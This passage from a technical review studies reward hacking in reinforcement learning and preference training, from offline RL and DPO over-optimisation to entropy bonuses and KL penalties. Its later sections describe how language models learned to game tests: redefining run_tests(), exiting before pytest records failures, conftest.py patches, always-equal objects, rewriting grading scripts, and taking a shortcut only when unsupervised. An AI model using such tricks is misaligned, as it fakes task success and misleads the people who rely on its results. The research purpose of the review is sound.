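$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big],$$

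where $D$ is the log and $\mu$ is a distribution of actions close to what the current policy would do. The first term lowers the values of actions that the policy favours, the second raises the values of logged actions, and the third is the ordinary fit to the targets. Actions that the policy favours and the log lacks lose the most. With a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

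Kumar and colleagues reported final returns that were often two to five times those of earlier offline methods. Pessimism also has a cost, since it can hide good actions that the log happens to lack. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present their successor method partly as a cure for excessive pessimism. (Pessimism can also guide the choice among outputs that a model has already sampled.)

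None of this helps if the logged rewards are wrong. If one of the logged boats circled in the lagoon, the data used to train a pessimistic $Q$ contain good evidence that circling scores well.

### Preference training without new outputs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict the results. They then train the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

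*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model by using this formula in reverse. It treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward and fits it to the comparisons by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training needs no new samples.

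This loss can amplify an error that imitation would only copy. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the difference inside $\sigma$ equals $\log 1.5$, so the log-ratio of long to short must grow by $\log 1.5/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ that is about 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the long summary over the short one by about 58. If the two were equally likely at the start, the model now writes the long one in 98% of these cases. With $\beta=1$ it would be 60%. RLHF with the same $\beta$ would have the same optimum, so the amplification comes from the objective, not sampling.

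In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether such methods over-optimise in practice. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset (the win rate). As the models moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint reached their highest win rate after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

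The decline followed a curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had reported for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Performance on this curve is $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A quadratic in $d$ fits the win rates about as well, so the match is not strong evidence of a shared cause. Length explains only part of the decline, since a version that corrected for length also over-optimised.

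Performance can fall even when no evaluator scores new outputs because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose the model starts with 40% on the preferred response, 40% on the rejected one and 20% on all others. Training could move these to 73%, 7% and 20%, or to 4%, 0.4% and 95.6%. Both policies make the preferred response about ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have nearly the same loss. But the second policy almost always writes a response that nobody has compared with another.

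In a toy task with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data, and both compared sequences became less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar fall in language models, where the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected test responses fell after DPO. Such a fall is not always harmful. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, performance improved at first as the likelihood of preferred responses dropped.

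This drift can do as much damage as reward hacking, but no score rewards the policy for moving towards the uncompared responses, and the loss is the same whichever of them it moves to.

Later work often returns to sampling responses from the model during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses methods that repeatedly generate responses from the updated model and have an annotator compare them. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) uses the same mathematical term offline and online, but with opposite signs. The term discourages responses unlike the data in offline training, because nobody will check them, and encourages them in online training, because annotators will then compare them. Encouraging unfamiliar responses helps only if the annotators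 judge them well.

### When the gradient passes through the evaluator

If the evaluator is a neural network, a trainer can compute how its score would change if the output changed slightly, and use this slope as well as the score itself. The trainer can then find an error without happening to sample an output that the evaluator misjudges.

Adversarial examples are the best-known case. An attacker keeps an image classifier's parameters fixed and adjusts a picture's pixels along the gradient of the score for a wrong label. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it differently. According to FAR.AI, Szegedy and colleagues first described such examples in 2013, and a leading defence of 2022 could guarantee only 54.6% accuracy against one kind of invisible change.

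A linear scorer shows how much following the gradient helps. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. The gradient gives the sign of each weight, and changing every pixel by 0.01 in that direction raises the score by 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 up or down at random typically moves the score by only about 0.01. The gradient's increase is 100 standard deviations above the average for random changes, so random sampling would practically never find it.

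Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, applied the principle to the parameters of an image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. If $y_\theta$ is the finished image for a given starting noise, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \hat r(y_\theta)=\Big(\frac{\partial y_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_y\,\hat r(y_\theta).$$

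Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names to raise the score of a classifier that rates how attractive an image is. Their method raised the score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced very similar high-scoring images. The model still generated every image that was scored. But it didn't have to generate an exploit first, because the slope of the score at an ordinary image was enough to start moving the model towards one.

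The offline agents on Hopper learned in a similar way. DDPG adjusts the policy to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))$ by following the gradient through $Q$. The log of rewards was fixed, but the policy could still submit any action to $Q$, the evaluator that the algorithm had built from the log.

Clark and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that maximising expected reward makes it unavoidable. If one image has the highest score, the best policy produces only that image, even if that score is accurate. Collapse alone is therefore weak evidence of an evaluator error. The repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns described in *Explore or Converge?* (2026) look more like evaluator errors. *GARDO* (2025) notes that even larger reward models remain vulnerable to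 images unlike their training data.

A test suite that returns only pass or fail provides no gradient to backpropagate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same problem with scores from physics simulations, and notes that backpropagation then requires a learned, differentiable substitute even when accurate scores are available. The substitute speeds up training but is a new evaluator with its own errors.

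### Does the evaluator have to be updated where the policy goes?

A reward model also learns from a dataset, and the policy can reach situations that this dataset doesn't cover. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents with a reward predictor fitted to comparisons of short video clips. They normally kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned, but in one variant they used only comparisons from the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

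A program made the comparisons in this test using the game's real score, so human error cannot explain the result. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback has to continue during training. They do not say how often the odd behaviour occurred.

More recent work also finds that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, but suggests that new labels may not be necessary to correct this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted by how likely the current policy is to write each response. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's new outputs and led to a better policy without further labels.

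Reweighting works poorly, however, when the old data contains few or no examples of what the policy now writes. If a kind of response made up 0.1% of the old data and makes up 10% of what the policy now writes, each old example gets a weight of 100, but a set of 10,000 responses contains only about ten such examples. A response that the starting model never wrote has no examples to reweight. Fujimoto and colleagues raised the same objection to reweighting logged actions.

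*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of retraining with fresh feedback in a simulated benchmark. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, although the gains diminished. Restarting each round from the base model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. So updating the evaluator does not necessarily undo what the policy has already learned from the evaluator's errors.

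In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) added penalties during training without changing the reward model. A language model periodically reads the policy's rollouts and writes penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to reward, and a judge applies them to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but scores on external benchmarks eventually declined. With the penalties, training could run longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the behaviours already found, which suggests that one round of retraining was not enough.

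It also matters who judges the new outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's current responses, but uses the reward model's own scores to sort them into good and bad. This may sharpen distinctions the reward model already gets roughly right, but a response it badly overrates will probably be labeled good, reinforcing the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator trained together can converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Human judges avoid some of this circularity, but FAR.AI notes that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool them.

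An evaluator can stay accurate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct, and compared these probabilities with an answer key over 25,600 samples per run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The judge's calibration error, the typical gap between its probabilities and the share of correct answers, was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model.

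But the ordinary judge also tended to score correct answers too low, so the absence of reward hacking may be due to the task as much as to the calibration. The runs were less than half as long as Deng and colleagues' average run. The result shows that a good judge can stay accurate while a small policy changes over a short run, but it is weak evidence about longer training or tasks with no answer key.

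### Who picks the scored point, and whether errors attract the policy

A fixed dataset keeps a policy from seeking out evaluator errors if training only copies the data. It gives much less protection if training builds a reward or value function from the data and then maximises it. The methods differ in what determines which points get a score or label, and in whether errors in those scores or labels draw the policy towards those points.

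| Method | Who picks the points | Does an error attract the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of fixed data | The people who collected the data | No, the policy copies it at the rate in the data |
| DAgger | The policy, through the situations it reaches | No, the policy copies the expert's error |
| Direct preference optimization | The people who collected the pairs | Training can amplify a bias in the pairs, and nothing scores new outputs |
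| Offline reinforcement learning with learned values | The log for rewards, the policy for value estimates | Yes, and no new reward corrects the value estimate |
| Reinforcement learning with a fixed evaluator | The policy | Yes, once a rollout hits the error |
| Backpropagation through a reward model | The policy | Yes, from any output where the slope leads towards the error |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model retrained on fresh judgments | The policy | Yes, until retraining removes the error |

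## Do more samples and entropy bonuses lead to more exploits?

When a fixed evaluator has an error, reinforcement learning rewards any rollout that hits it, so sampling more rollouts or making them more varied should produce more exploits. The same changes should also produce more correct solutions, and which effect is larger depends on what the policy could do when training began. The best-known early exploits came from agents that started with no skills.

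### Agents that started without knowledge

The boat that circled in a lagoon was playing CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), each circle brought the boat back to three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues classify the targets as reward shaping, which is extra reward for steps toward a goal. This extra reward can change which policy scores best. A boat that steers at random will presumably hit a target long before it finishes a race, so the exploit's rewards were easy to find. OpenAI does not report how much training the agent needed.

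In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, this algorithm makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to all 1.7 million parameters of each copy, plays one game with each, and moves the network's parameters towards a weighted average of the best 50. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. In one of three runs on Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, the agent found a bug. After finishing the first level, it hopped about, seemingly at random, and the game kept awarding points instead of starting the second level.

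That run averaged 263,242 points over 30 evaluation games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The large standard deviation is consistent with a bug that worked in about eight of the 30 games and gave nearly a million points each time. At a checkpoint after at most two hours, no run had averaged more than 8,000, so finding the exploit took thousands of processor-hours and some luck.

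In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. After hundreds of millions of games, seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not on the ground.

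At first, these agents rarely found either the exploit or the intended solution. A language model starts with a lot of knowledge, so it may already often write correct programs and almost never write exploits, or the reverse.

### Temperature and the number of rollouts

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number $z$, and samples tokens with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the *temperature*. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose that at one point, with a temperature of 1, a model has a 1% chance of choosing an exploit and a 99% chance of choosing ordinary code. At a temperature of 1.5, the exploit's chance would be 4.5%, and at 0.3 it would be about two in ten million.

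High temperatures also damage long outputs. If a correct program requires the 99% option at each of 100 such points, its probability is 37% at a temperature of 1 and 1% at 1.5. The extra randomness makes a solution that needs many ordinary choices in a row less likely, while making an exploit that needs one unusual choice more likely.

Drawing more rollouts per prompt doesn't change the policy's distribution, but it gives each rare output more chances to appear. With the group normalisation described earlier, going from 16 to 64 rollouts about doubles the average update towards a rare exploit, but it also quadruples the samples per step. Exploitation can therefore begin after fewer training steps but more total rollouts.

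### Paying for variety

An entropy bonus changes the training objective, whereas temperature changes only the sampling, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The entropy at position $t$ of an output is

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. In the form that Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, give, training maximises the usual objective plus $\lambda\sum_t H_t$. (They call the coefficient $\beta$, which is the KL coefficient here.)

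In the one-parameter policy from earlier, this bonus multiplies the plain gradient by $1-\lambda\theta$. An exploit with a baseline rate of 0.01% has $\theta=-9.2$, so the initial push toward it is 9% stronger with $\lambda=0.01$ and 92% stronger with $\lambda=0.1$. The bonus hardly restrains the exploit later on, since the policy settles at $\theta=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, it then exploits in more than 99.99% of rollouts. But a language model has far more than two options, and the bonus pushes up the probability of every rare one, including nonsense.

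Perhaps for this reason, entropy bonuses have helped language models less than other learners. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) contrasts their small gains in language-model training with large ones in robotics and games. *Magistral* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, found the bonus unstable. With the same coefficient, entropy fell in a run on mathematics alone and rose too much in a run on mathematics and code.

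The Magistral team instead raised the upper clipping limit, which caps how much one update can increase a token's probability. Under a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 0.1% can reach only about 0.12% in one update before the incentive to raise it further disappears. A higher limit lets rare tokens become more likely faster, whether they belong to a correct step or the first line of an exploit.

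A *curiosity bonus* pays the policy for surprising outputs. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measure surprise as the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens,

$$B=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, and replace the score $\hat r$ with

$$\hat r+\omega\min\!\left(\frac{|\hat r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\right).$$

The weight $\omega$ usually shrinks during training, $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and $\kappa$ caps the bonus relative to the score. Without the cap, the policy could earn the bonus by writing improbable nonsense, which would be a new exploit.

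The curiosity bonus depends on which tokens the policy samples, whereas the entropy at a position doesn't depend on the token sampled there. Dai and colleagues prove that, among correct responses, their bonus gives the more surprising ones a larger relative increase in probability. In the proof, a response is correct if the checker accepts it, so the result also covers exploits.

This could matter a lot for pass/fail tests. If 15 correct programs and one exploit all pass, their scores without the bonus are equal and the group produces no update. If the correct programs are equally surprising and the exploit is slightly more so, the bonus breaks the tie, and group normalisation turns even a tiny difference into an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, for the exploit. In practice, correct programs differ in how surprising they are, which weakens the effect. Averaging over tokens also weakens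 it. One choice with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.046 to $B$ in a 200-token program, so a program that is ordinary apart from one decisive line gets only a slightly larger bonus.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

When training subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the score, the best policy follows the formula that direct preference optimization uses in reverse,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

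where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that moving a little probability onto output $y$ changes the penalised score by $\hat r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, up to a constant. At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every output, since otherwise shifting probability from one output to another would help.

Suppose an exploit has a baseline rate of 0.0001 and scores 1 point more than everything else. At $\beta=0.2$, the exponential is $e^5\approx148$, and the exploit makes up about 1.5% of outputs. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponential is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the share rises to 69%. Halving the penalty again, to $\beta=0.05$, raises it above 99.99%. The exploit passes 50% when $\beta$ falls below roughly the score advantage divided by $\log(1/p_0)$, which is about 0.11 here. An exploit a hundred times rarer would reach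 only 2.2% at $\beta=0.1$, but 99.8% at $\beta=0.05$.

The multiplier depends only on the score, so a KL penalty holds back a rare correct solution just as much as a rare exploit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports this effect in a coding task where the model could define its own test function. Without regularisation, up to 49.8% of responses exploited this freedom while giving a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty reduced the exploits, but it also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, which removed most of the benefit of training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report better results from steering training towards flat regions, where small changes in the parameters make little difference. They argue that reward models tend to be more accurate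 there.

If an exploit and a correct program get the same score, the exponentials cancel, and the optimum keeps their starting ratio for any $\beta$. A model that starts out writing one exploit for every 100 correct programs would still do so at the optimum. On a problem where exploits start out more common than correct programs, they would stay more common. Real training can drift from this ratio because it stops before the optimum and because what the model learns on one problem affects others.

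An entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, apart from a constant. With both terms in the objective, the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,e^{\hat r(y)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

The first factor is the starting policy's distribution over whole outputs, flattened as if by a temperature of $1+\lambda/\beta$. When a correct program and an exploit earn the same reward, a KL penalty therefore preserves the starting policy's preference between them, and an entropy bonus weakens it.

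### Few direct tests

Very few experiments measure how an entropy bonus affects exploits. Dai et al. and Cheng et al. evaluated their methods mainly on the accuracy of mathematics answers.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to write strategies that score well under simulated regulations. They made these by removing later amendments from real regulations, so they knew which loopholes existed. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it to the prompt and continued training. In three environments, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, they varied the settings one at a time.

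| Setting | Values tested | Average share of known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (temperature 1, no KL penalty) | | 0.70 |
| Temperature | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |

The figures for the separate environments all come in steps of 0.1, which suggests ten known loopholes in each. If so, the baseline found 21 of the 30 loopholes, the lowest temperature setting 17 and the highest 24. The entropy settings found 19, 22 and 20, and chance alone could produce differences that small. Temperature has a clearer effect, because the share of loopholes found never falls as the temperature rises, but here too Liu and colleagues give only one figure per setting and no error bars.

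A loophole also counted as found if it turned up at least once, so the table measures only discovery. An entropy bonus might still change how quickly one exploit takes over a policy. A KL coefficient of 0.5 made no difference to discovery, although the formula above suggests that it should keep rare outputs rare. This is possibly because ten training iterations are too few for the policy to move far from its starting point, in which case the penalty would have little effect.

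### 325 coding runs

Deng and colleagues provide more evidence about sampling and task order. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, mostly between 16 and 64. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

In 305 of the 325 runs, the prompt stated that run_tests() would evaluate the model's program but did not show the function. If the model wrote its own run_tests(), the scorer ran that version. A program got half a point for compiling and 3 more points for passing either the real tests or the model's own. The detector counted a program as an exploit if it failed the real tests but passed its own. It also counted any program with a harmful test function, such as one that accepts a placeholder solution, even if the program itself was correct.

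More rollouts per problem could bring onset forward, and the initial exploit rate did not determine when onset came. The learning rate also seems to matter a great deal. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches onset. In the only set-up they evaluated with a lower learning rate, their simulation and their comparison between real runs both had an error of exactly zero, as would happen if no run had reached onset.

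Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table of the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and anything else for each problem. In each simulated step, SimHack draws rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them for every problem, including problems outside the batch. The team fits the strength of these updates to a few real training runs. Some problems spread exploits to others much more than their own exploit rates would suggest.

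The team fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight set-ups of the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with a 23.5% difference between one set of five real runs and another. The simulator still does better when the set-up with zero error is left out (12.9% against 26.9%). It also ranked the set-ups more reliably, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

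Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which training presents the problems. They picked the four hand-designed orders that, as described earlier, delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with simpler orders (a random one, one with the easiest problems first, and two sorted by initial exploit rate). The share of correct programs without exploits before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The ten runs needed to fit the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model.

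Even with this remedy, a run that lasts twice as long may still reach the onset of the exploit. The simulator also needs earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the exploit, so it cannot choose an order that delays an exploit nobody has noticed.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers weaker evidence that curricula help. Repetition is a common way to game a judge model, and the paper's method lowered a measure of it from 11.5 in the untrained model to 7.5, while a baseline method raised it to 13.6. But the paper's method also replaced ordinary scores with pairwise comparisons, so the improvement may not come from the curriculum.

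### When the exploit is the easy option

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the opposite situation, where the exploit is easy and the intended behaviour is hard to find. They turned small grid games designed for AI safety research into text. The model sees the grid as characters, writes its thoughts and picks one of four moves. The games have an observed reward, which training maximises, and a hidden reward for what the designers wanted.

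Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. In a boat race on a grid, the intended behaviour is to drive laps, but the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile that gives reward for each crossing in the right direction. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward reached about 22 while the hidden reward stayed near 0. A lap would have earned the hidden reward, but the models never sampled one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence: a model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward, and nothing pushes it to explore further.

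They tried several ways to widen the search. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in another game but did not prevent it. A longer record of past moves made no difference, nor did a method that credits each move separately. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits unchanged. At 0.1, the models produced incoherent text and the reward collapsed.

The collapse is roughly what the combined formula predicts. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 used in these runs, an entropy coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to flattening the starting policy at a temperature of 11. The smaller coefficient corresponds to a temperature of 2. That should also have damaged the text, so those runs probably stopped far short of their optimum. Çağatan and Zhao give no figures for either coefficient and say only that the results matched the main runs or had collapsed.

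Each group also contained only four rollouts. If a model drove a lap in 1% of episodes, about 4% of groups would contain a lap, so larger groups would have been an obvious thing to try.

Finding the intended behaviour probably would not have been enough either. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps without any training on the game but earned an observed reward of only 24. The trained models earned almost as much by stepping back and forth, so even if they had sampled laps, there would have been little extra reward to reinforce that behaviour.

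In another of the games, a shortcut costs the agent a penalty, but the penalty shows up in the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, with a hidden reward of about 25. It is unlikely to have scored that high if it took the shortcut under supervision, so it had probably learned the safe route and used it only when supervised. In that case more exploration would not have helped, because the shortcut earns a higher observed reward when the supervisor is away.

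The island game is a better example of a search that stopped too early. The models misidentified water as the goal and walked into it, which ends the episode. The game deducts a point for each step, so entering the water quickly scored better than wandering around. Reaching the real goal would have scored far higher, and one run of the largest model learned to reach it, with a reward of about 45. A wider search could have improved both the score and the behaviour in this game.

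### Varied tokens and varied strategies

The entropy bonus did not produce that wider search because it rewards variety in each token separately, while a lap needs a series of moves that fit together. Suppose a lap takes eight moves, and at each one the policy picks the lap's move 10% of the time and the exploit's move otherwise. It would complete a lap in one attempt out of 100 million. Raising the 10% to 20% would improve this only to about one in 390,000.

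Another policy might decide at the start, with 1% probability, to drive a lap, and then make each of the eight moves correctly 95% of the time. It would complete a lap in about one attempt out of 150. Its choices contain only about 0.07 nats of entropy, compared with 2.6 for the policy that chooses at random at every move. An entropy bonus would therefore be larger for the random policy, even though that policy almost never completes a lap.

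The gridworld models also write out their thoughts before every move, so most of their tokens are explanation, and the easiest way to raise entropy is to vary the wording. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that token-level entropy produces local variation, while the task requires the model to stick with a different course.

The evolution strategy that found the Q*bert bug explores differently. Chrabaszcz and colleagues add noise to the network's parameters once, then have it play a whole game, always choosing its highest-rated move. Each copy therefore follows one altered strategy throughout the game. This may partly explain how the method found an exploit that required long play after the first level, although only one run in three found it.

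Rewarding varied strategies directly requires a way to tell them apart. Dai and colleagues tried to do this by converting each response into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, grouping similar responses into cells, and counting how often each cell came up. Most responses landed in the same few cells, so the counts did little to distinguish them.

Still, choosing a token sometimes means choosing a strategy. Cheng and colleagues found higher entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences unlike those the starting model usually wrote. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* also notes that entropy is high at a small number of positions, which makes a uniform bonus inefficient.

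Coding exploits often begin at such a position. A model that starts to define run_tests(), or that writes an "if" statement for one of the example inputs, needs only a few more lines to finish the exploit. With token-level randomness, a model should therefore find short exploits more easily than long intended solutions. If so, an entropy bonus is more dangerous in Deng and colleagues' environments than it is helpful in the gridworlds, but no experiment has compared the two.

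### Is the exploit or the intended solution rarer?

Extra exploration mostly increases the chance of sampling behaviors that the starting policy rarely produces. Suppose a model writes correct programs 10% of the time and an exploit 0.01% of the time. In a step with 256 rollouts, a correct program is practically certain to appear, and the exploit has a 2.5% chance. With 1,024 rollouts, the exploit's chance rises to 9.7%, while the chance of a correct program barely changes. If the two rates are swapped, the exploit is practically certain to appear in the first step, and the extra rollouts raise the chance of a correct program from 2.5% to 9.7%.

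So the same setting can speed up exploitation on one task and counteract it on another. The effect depends on how the initial exploit rate compares with the rate of correct programs on the same problems, which may also be one reason why the initial exploit rate did not determine when exploitation began in Deng and colleagues' runs. A developer who wants to know whether more rollouts are safe should measure both rates.

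When the intended solution is rarer than the exploit, finding it helps only if the evaluator also scores it higher. The evaluator does so in the island case, so more exploration should make the drowning strategy less common. In the unsupervised shortcut case, a policy that explored everything would still take the shortcut, because the evaluator doesn't score the intended solution higher.

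## Do language models in training find exploits that nobody showed them?

Some do, while others train for hundreds of steps without picking up an exploit that would have earned reward from the start. Much depends on where the exploit's baseline rate comes from. In some experiments the researchers add no information about the exploit, so the policy can draw only on what it learned earlier. In others they describe the exploit in a prompt or in training documents, or the fine-tuning data contains examples of cheating. Even the unaided models have usually learned from a great deal of text about programming. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding model may already have learned how ending a process early affects a test result.

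### Exploits found without help

*Steering RL Training* describes a fairly clean case of a model finding an exploit that nobody showed it. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on LeetCode programming problems with the same loophole that Deng and colleagues used. The prompt names the test function, run_tests(), and a program can replace that function with its own version.

Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasures, exploits outnumbered correct programs after about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the model exploited the loophole on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it wrote a correct program but still defined its own test function. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the model had not just memorised one name. A model trained on the same problems without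 the loophole stayed near 0%.

At 256 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.09% gives about one attempt every four steps. The policy therefore probably found the loophole within the first few steps, and most of the delay came from amplification, as in the earlier calculation for the planted word "Tuesday". The exploits also varied more than the team expected from such a small model. Some test functions returned immediately, some checked only a few hard-coded cases, and some printed the test values without checking them.

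Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, gave their models even less to go on. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition programming problems and showed it only the problem statement. The score was the fraction of tests passed in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and there were three known ways to fake a pass:

- end the process with a success code before pytest records a failure
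- return an object that counts as equal to everything
- add a configuration file, conftest.py, that makes pytest report failures as passes

The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the exploit rate approached 0.65.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the exploit is in plain view. The model has to combine numbers into an expression that equals a target. It sees one file with the problem and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can change both. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models on this task with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the environment, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

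The same pattern appears in larger systems. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary of an OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model o3-mini learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions when it had access to both the program and its tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that, in four purpose-built environments, models often found loopholes without instruction. Some overstated the correctness of their answers, and some manipulated an exposed score field. Ordinary performance measures sometimes failed to reveal this because they stayed level or improved.

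### Exploits that models missed

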